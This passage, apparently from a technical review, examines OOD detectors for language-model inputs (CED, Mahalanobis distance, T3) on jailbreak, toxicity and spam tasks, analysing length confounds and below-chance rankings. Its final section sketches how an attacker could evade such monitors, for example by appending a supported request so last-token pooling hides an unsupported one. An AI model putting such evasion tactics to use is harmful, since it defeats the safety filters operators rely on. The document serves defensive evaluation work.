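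When the number of alternatives was tuned on labelled examples, fDBD beat the best rival by 1 to 4.5 points on CSQA and two sets of mathematics problems, using one Llama and one Qwen model. Its AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.78. The task was to detect wrong answers to reasoning questions, not false sentences in an encyclopedia passage, so these figures can't be used to rank fDBD against CED. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues also caution that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long, which leaves little to average over.

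## Does the score detect novelty, or text length and spread?

A detector can rank OOD inputs above ID ones for reasons unrelated to novelty. For example, if a benchmark's OOD texts are longer than its ID texts, any score that rises with length will do well. Saghir checked several scores for this, including an adaptation of CED, and found that CED's AUROC fell on three of four tasks once the ID and OOD texts had similar lengths. He also found some distances that rank OOD inputs as more normal than ID ones, which can happen when the OOD inputs form a tight group.

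### CED on toxic messages, jailbreaks and spam

The four tasks were ToxicChat (conversations with a chatbot), Jailbreak (prompts to a language model), HateSpeech (tweets) and Spam (text messages). The OOD texts were toxic conversations, prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules, hateful tweets and spam.

Saghir ran CED on Qwen3-0.6B, a small decoder model, and used the last token's vector as the embedding. He treated all the reference texts as one class, so he measured every distance to a single mean.

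Saghir's experiment tests CED in a new setting. It does not replicate the original study, which would require the original datasets and encoders. Hakyung Lee and colleagues used new request types and news topics as OOD, whereas a toxic message can be about any topic. They also had thousands of labelled reference texts for some datasets, while Saghir had at most 250 per task, so a weak result here would not refute theirs. One advantage of Saghir's version is that he fixed the constants at 0.7 and 0.2 instead of searching for the best values.

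The oracle term was probably nearly useless because the reference set had far fewer texts than the 1,024 dimensions of Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings. Saghir also gives no result for plain Mahalanobis distance on the same last-token embeddings, so we can't tell from his test how much the exemplars added.

### Matching the lengths

Saghir pooled the ID and OOD texts of each task and sorted them into ten bins by token count. From each bin he drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts, skipping any bin that lacked one of the two. He then computed AUROC over all the texts he had drawn, and averaged the result over five random draws.

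Suppose the bank tests a detector that only counts words. Eight of ten supported requests are short and two are long, while two of ten unsupported requests are short and eight are long. Of the 100 pairs, the unsupported request is longer in 64 and ties in 32, so the AUROC is 0.80. The bank then matches the groups by length, keeping two supported and two unsupported requests of each length. The unsupported request is now longer in 4 of 16 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUROC falls to 0.50.

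The table shows how matching affected CED. The length ratios are based on the texts Saghir used for his own score, all of which have at least six tokens.

| Task | Mean OOD length ÷ mean ID length | CED, all texts | CED, matched | 95% interval, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2.29 | 0.566 | 0.520 | 0.459–0.582 |
| Jailbreak | 3.27 | 0.839 | 0.626 | 0.567–0.711 |
| HateSpeech | 1.00 | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.507–0.623 |
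| Spam | 2.34 | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.749–0.900 |

Matching the texts by length hurt CED most on Jailbreak, where the lengths had differed most, and removed nearly two-thirds of its advantage over chance. On Spam, CED kept most of its advantage, so it must have detected something besides length. Its performance didn't drop on HateSpeech, where the average lengths were already equal. On ToxicChat, its result after matching is indistinguishable from chance.

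Joining texts may itself make CED sensitive to length. A long input probably gets a larger share of the last token's attention than a short one, and so moves the joined embedding more, regardless of topic. Nobody seems to have tested this.

#### A different set of texts

Matching changes which texts are in the test, so a drop in AUROC isn't purely an effect of length. The matched Jailbreak set contains mostly the shorter attacks and the longer harmless prompts. Short attacks might be harder to detect for another reason, such as lacking the elaborate role-play of the long ones. Saghir kept only 43% of the Jailbreak texts and 30% of the Spam texts when matching for his own score. He matched each method separately, so the percentages for CED may differ somewhat.

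A cleaner test would be to shorten or lengthen the same texts and measure how the score changes. Saghir did this for two of his candidate features by cutting texts to between 32 and 512 tokens. Their correlations with length were 0.63 and 0.71 in absolute value. He reports no such test for CED.

Two other scores changed much more than CED did. Input-D²H, which Saghir adapted from a hallucination detector, measures how widely a text's token vectors scatter and how far they drift between layers. It had the best AUROC on the full Spam set, 0.919, but fell to 0.530 on the matched set, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Input-TV measures how unevenly a text's distance from the ID data changes from layer to layer. Its AUROC on Spam rose from 0.528 to 0.805, apparently because the difference in length had been hiding a useful signal.

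### Rankings below chance

The other failure concerns Saghir's own score, the trajectory radius. For each text, nine numbers summarise how the model's internal vectors change from layer to layer. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between those numbers and their average over the ID reference texts.

On held-out, length-matched HateSpeech texts, this distance had an AUROC of 0.444 (95% interval 0.405 to 0.492), so it tended to rank ordinary tweets as more anomalous than hateful ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 on the same tweets, using the same nine numbers. On ToxicChat, the distance had an AUROC of 0.457, with an interval that includes chance (0.5), and the classifier reached 0.656.

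Reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC only from 0.444 to 0.556, still short of the classifier's result. Saghir also trained a classifier on the distance alone that could fit a flexible curve to it, and it reached 0.547 on HateSpeech. Most of the useful information apparently lies in the direction from the reference mean, which the distance does not capture.

Ordinary embeddings can produce the same failure. Saghir averaged the final-layer vectors of each text and measured the cosine distance to its ten nearest ID neighbours. The AUROC was 0.891 on the held-out Spam texts but 0.302 on ToxicChat. A moderator who started with the conversations at the largest distances would have found fewer toxic ones than a moderator who read in random order.

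### Displacement plus spread

In all four tasks, the centre of the OOD group was farther from the reference mean than the centre of the ID group, so the positions of the centres don't explain why two of the tasks were ranked backward. In those two tasks, the OOD texts were also packed more tightly around their own centre than the ID texts were, and this can outweigh the difference in position.

To see why, write the squared distance of a point $z$ from the reference mean $\mu$ as

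$$q(z)=(z-\mu)^\top P\,(z-\mu),$$

where $P$ is the inverse covariance matrix of the reference texts. Let a group of texts have centre $\nu$ and covariance $C$. The step from $\mu$ to $z$ consists of a step from $\mu$ to $\nu$ and another from $\nu$ to $z$, so

$$q(z)=(\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu)+2(z-\nu)^\top P(\nu-\mu)+(z-\nu)^\top P(z-\nu).$$

Now average over the group. The first term is the same for every text. The middle term averages to zero, because the deviations from a group's own centre cancel out. The last term averages to $\text{tr}(PC)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $PC$. This leaves

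$$\mathbb{E}[q(z)]=\underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{displacement}}+\underbrace{\text{tr}(PC)}_{\text{spread}} .$$

Suppose the ID texts have a displacement of 0 and a spread of 9, while the OOD texts have a displacement of 4 and a spread of 3. The mean squared distance to the reference mean is 0 + 9 = 9 for the ID texts and 4 + 3 = 7 for the OOD texts, so the OOD texts are closer on average even though their centre is farther away.

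On HateSpeech, displacement raised the OOD average by 0.38 relative to the ID average, but spread lowered it by 2.08. On Spam, displacement raised it by 5.09 and spread by 4.34, so both helped the detector.

#### From averages to rankings

The identity is exact for averages, but AUROC depends on comparisons between individual texts. Suppose two ID texts lie on a line at −3 and 3, so their mean squared distance from 0 is 9. Two OOD texts at 0.27 and 3.73 have a lower mean, about 7. The farther OOD text outranks both ID texts and the nearer one outranks neither, so the AUROC is 0.50 rather than below 0.50, even though the OOD mean is lower.

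With more features, the averages are a better guide. If both groups are normally distributed and spread evenly over nine features, averages of 9 and 7 from the same displacements and spreads give an AUROC of about 0.36. This is because summing nine independent deviations makes individual squared distances vary less relative to their mean. In all eight of Saghir's comparisons (four tasks, each with development and held-out texts), the group with the larger mean squared distance tended to rank higher.

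#### A cluster between two classes

The bank could cause this problem by discarding its class labels. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the transfer requests have their mean at (4, 5) and the lost-card requests at (8, 1). Suppose balance questions form a tight cluster at (6, 3), halfway between the two means. With separate class means, a balance question stands out because its squared distance is 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 10, while every stored request has a squared distance of 2.

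If the bank treats all its requests as one class, their mean is also (6, 3). The balance questions then have a distance of zero, so the detector scores them as more typical than any real request. The stored requests still have an average distance of 2, because the new covariance matrix includes the gap between the two classes as ordinary spread. Labels may therefore matter more for Mahalanobis distance than CED's random-oracle experiment suggested, at least when new requests fall between known classes.

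### Changing the spread

Saghir tested the effect of spread by moving the OOD points while leaving their centre and all the ID points where they were. Each OOD point moved directly towards or away from its group's centre:

$$z'=\nu+\alpha(z-\nu),\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\text{spread of ID}}{\text{spread of OOD}}}.$$

This choice of $\alpha$ makes the two spreads equal. In the example with spreads of 9 and 3, $\alpha$ is 1.73, and the OOD average rises from 7 to 4 + 9 = 13. He applied this adjustment to the held-out texts of the four tasks and to two samples from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings.

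| Test | Texts per class | AUROC before | AUROC with equal spread | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 62 | 0.457 | 0.572 | +0.036 to +0.208 |
| HateSpeech | 251 | 0.444 | 0.545 | +0.029 to +0.143 |
| Jailbreak | 18 | 0.657 | 0.685 | −0.042 to +0.138 |
| Spam | 93 | 0.742 | 0.636 | −0.140 to −0.046 |
| Civil Comments, validation | 451 | 0.478 | 0.542 | +0.026 to +0.095 |
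| Civil Comments, test | 872 | 0.467 | 0.488 | −0.011 to +0.054 |

Spread clearly affects the ranking. Widening the OOD group raised AUROC on ToxicChat and HateSpeech, and narrowing it on Spam removed part of a useful signal. But with equal spread, the distance score still performed worse than the labelled classifier on ToxicChat and HateSpeech. On Civil Comments, AUROC was still below 0.5 after the change, even though the OOD texts then had the larger mean squared distance.

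The experiment explains the geometry but not why hateful tweets cluster more tightly than ordinary ones. It may also create points that no real text would produce. An operator couldn't use it as a correction, because it requires knowing which inputs are OOD.

Saghir tried corrections that need no OOD labels, with mixed results. One scored a text as anomalous if its distance was unusually large or small for an ID text. This raised the Civil Comments result from 0.468 to 0.502, about chance, but lowered Jailbreak from 0.748 to 0.666 and Spam from 0.831 to 0.691. Scaling the centred features to length one raised Civil Comments to 0.521, but the interval still included chance. Choosing the score's direction from labelled validation examples raised the average over the four main tasks from 0.575 to 0.625, but this requires labelled anomalies.

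### Where the reversal recurred

The reversal on HateSpeech and ToxicChat is unlikely to result from one particular choice of features. When Saghir repeated the feature selection without the task being tested, detection stayed below chance on both. Across five models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, detection was below chance on HateSpeech for all five and on ToxicChat for four, with exactly 0.500 for the fifth.

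New data gave some further support. The first Civil Comments sample was inconclusive, with an interval of 0.449 to 0.506. Saghir then fixed the procedure, doubled the sample and found an interval of 0.448 to 0.487 on new comments. Ironic tweets also ranked below non-ironic ones, with an AUROC of 0.435. A nearest-neighbour distance on the same nine features did no better, at 0.415.

The reversal did not recur in ten other stored evaluations. Five had intervals above chance, including news topics (0.687), DBpedia's encyclopedia categories (0.792) and prompt injections, which hide instructions in a model's input (0.711). The other five were inconclusive, though two, on offensive and toxic language, had estimates below chance (0.477 and 0.460). Jailbreak and Spam had not reversed in the main experiment either. The clear reversals all involve tone or attitude rather than a new topic, but three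 or four cases are too few to establish a rule.

Other kinds of score also do worse than chance on some tasks. In a comparison on development texts, the energy of Qwen3-0.6B's token predictions had an AUROC of 0.607 on ToxicChat, where nearest neighbours had 0.336. On Spam, energy had 0.338 and nearest neighbours had 0.925. An operator who tested either score on only one of these tasks could badly misjudge it.

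### What this means for CED

The same effect could apply to CED. Its first term is a squared Mahalanobis distance, so a tight OOD group lowers that term's average as the identity describes. The joined texts contribute squared distances too. If unsupported requests resemble one another more than supported ones do, CED could rank the unsupported requests as more in-distribution than the supported ones.

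There is no direct evidence that CED shares the trajectory radius's failures. CED's AUROC was above 0.5 on all four tasks, before and after matching. Saghir did not split CED's distances into displacement and spread, and he changed the spread only for his own score. The trajectory radius uses nine hand-designed summaries, while CED uses a full embedding, so the radius's failures don't necessarily apply to CED.

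On the length-matched development texts of ToxicChat, CED scored 0.520, better than the 0.336 for nearest neighbours on the same model. This improvement can't be attributed to the exemplars, because the two detectors also used different pooling and distances, and their test texts differed slightly.

The one-class version may also make CED look worse than it would with labels, because it counts the gaps between classes as ordinary spread. Saghir tested nearest neighbours and his own score on the six datasets from the CED paper, matching texts by word count. Nearest neighbours stayed above chance on all six, from 0.573 on Banking77 to 0.921 on ROSTD. His score was close to chance on four of them. He did not run CED in this test, so nobody yet knows how much of its original gain would remain after length matching.

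### Same source or different sources

Saghir took the ID and OOD texts for each task from one dataset, but a dataset can combine texts from different sources. The harmless prompts and the attacks in the Jailbreak dataset came from different places. Matching their lengths doesn't remove that difference, which may account for some of CED's remaining 0.626 there. In most tests of T3, the detector from *Trust The Typical*, the safe prompts also came from instruction datasets and the harmful texts from other sources.

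Both studies use Civil Comments. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.968 for T3 on toxic comments, with instructions to an assistant as the safe texts. Saghir's trajectory radius had an AUROC of 0.467 with non-toxic comments as the safe texts. The difference in source between the safe and toxic texts in the first study plausibly explains much of this gap. This is an inference, because T3 is a very different detector and neither study ran the same detector with both kinds of safe text.

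A same-source control would often be easy to run. For example, the WildGuardMix benchmark contains prompts labelled harmful and harmless, but Ganguly and colleagues took their safe test prompts from their usual instruction datasets. T3 had an AUROC of up to 0.888 on the human-labelled part of WildGuardMix. Using the benchmark's own harmless prompts would have shown how much of that result depended on the change of source.

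*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* by Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) gives some support from a different kind of detector. The detector breaks a model's internal vectors into sparse features, learns which features tend to follow which from layer to layer in ID texts, and treats unusual sequences as anomalies. They report that new classes from the same dataset were substantially harder to detect than texts from another dataset, which they attribute to the shared surface form. Performance on CLINC150 fell sharply with the smaller of their two models. They think its 150 request types were too fine-grained for the features to distinguish.

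Tight spread might also explain why plain distances sometimes did badly in the T3 tests despite the change of source. Ganguly and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC below 0.5 on five of six sets of harmful prompts, with a low of 0.224 on MaliciousInstruct. The prompts in such sets tend to be short and alike, while the reference prompts cover a very wide range of subjects. Neither study tested this explanation.

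The bank would learn little from a test that mixes its own requests with film reviews or toxic tweets. It needs to test with unsupported requests from its own customers that are about as long as the supported ones.

### Inputs written to resemble the exemplars

All these tests use texts that people wrote without the detector in mind. An attacker could try to write an unsupported or harmful request that looks like a stored exemplar. There seems to be no published test of CED or T3 against such requests.

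The closest test applies T3 to HILL, which disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 for separating HILL's prompts from safe prompts in the Dolly instruction dataset. They describe these attacks as "specifically crafted to evade OOD detection", but HILL was designed to exploit a language model's helpfulness, and its prompts were not fitted to the Dolly references or to T3's score. The HILL prompts also come from a different source than the safe prompts, so T3 may have detected HILL's fixed style of question.

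Detectors can fail when safe and harmful texts are close. In the hh-rlhf test, the preferred and rejected responses had cosine similarities above 0.95, and no detector did much better than chance. Nobody had written those responses to fool a detector, so deliberate attacks could plausibly be at least as hard to detect.

An attacker with a copy of the encoder could try many wordings of a request and keep the one with the lowest score. Against a left-to-right model with last-token pooling, a simple trick might be to end the text with a supported request, so that the last token belongs to it, as in "What is my balance? Send £50 to Anna." If CED's score partly reflects length, shortening the text might also help.

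CED's joined texts could make such an attack harder. The attacker would have to find a wording that resembles the oracle both alone and next to several auxiliaries, and the bank could keep the auxiliaries secret. But an input that nearly copies an exemplar will probably behave like it when joined to anything. In the attack on MixDiff's classifier, comparison with exemplars left the AUROC well below chance, which is a reason for caution.

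To test whether joining texts makes the detector harder to fool, it would be useful to fix the threshold, then let an attacker rewrite unsupported requests without changing their meaning, and compare how many get through with plain distance and with CED. The bank could run a small version with its own staff as the attackers.
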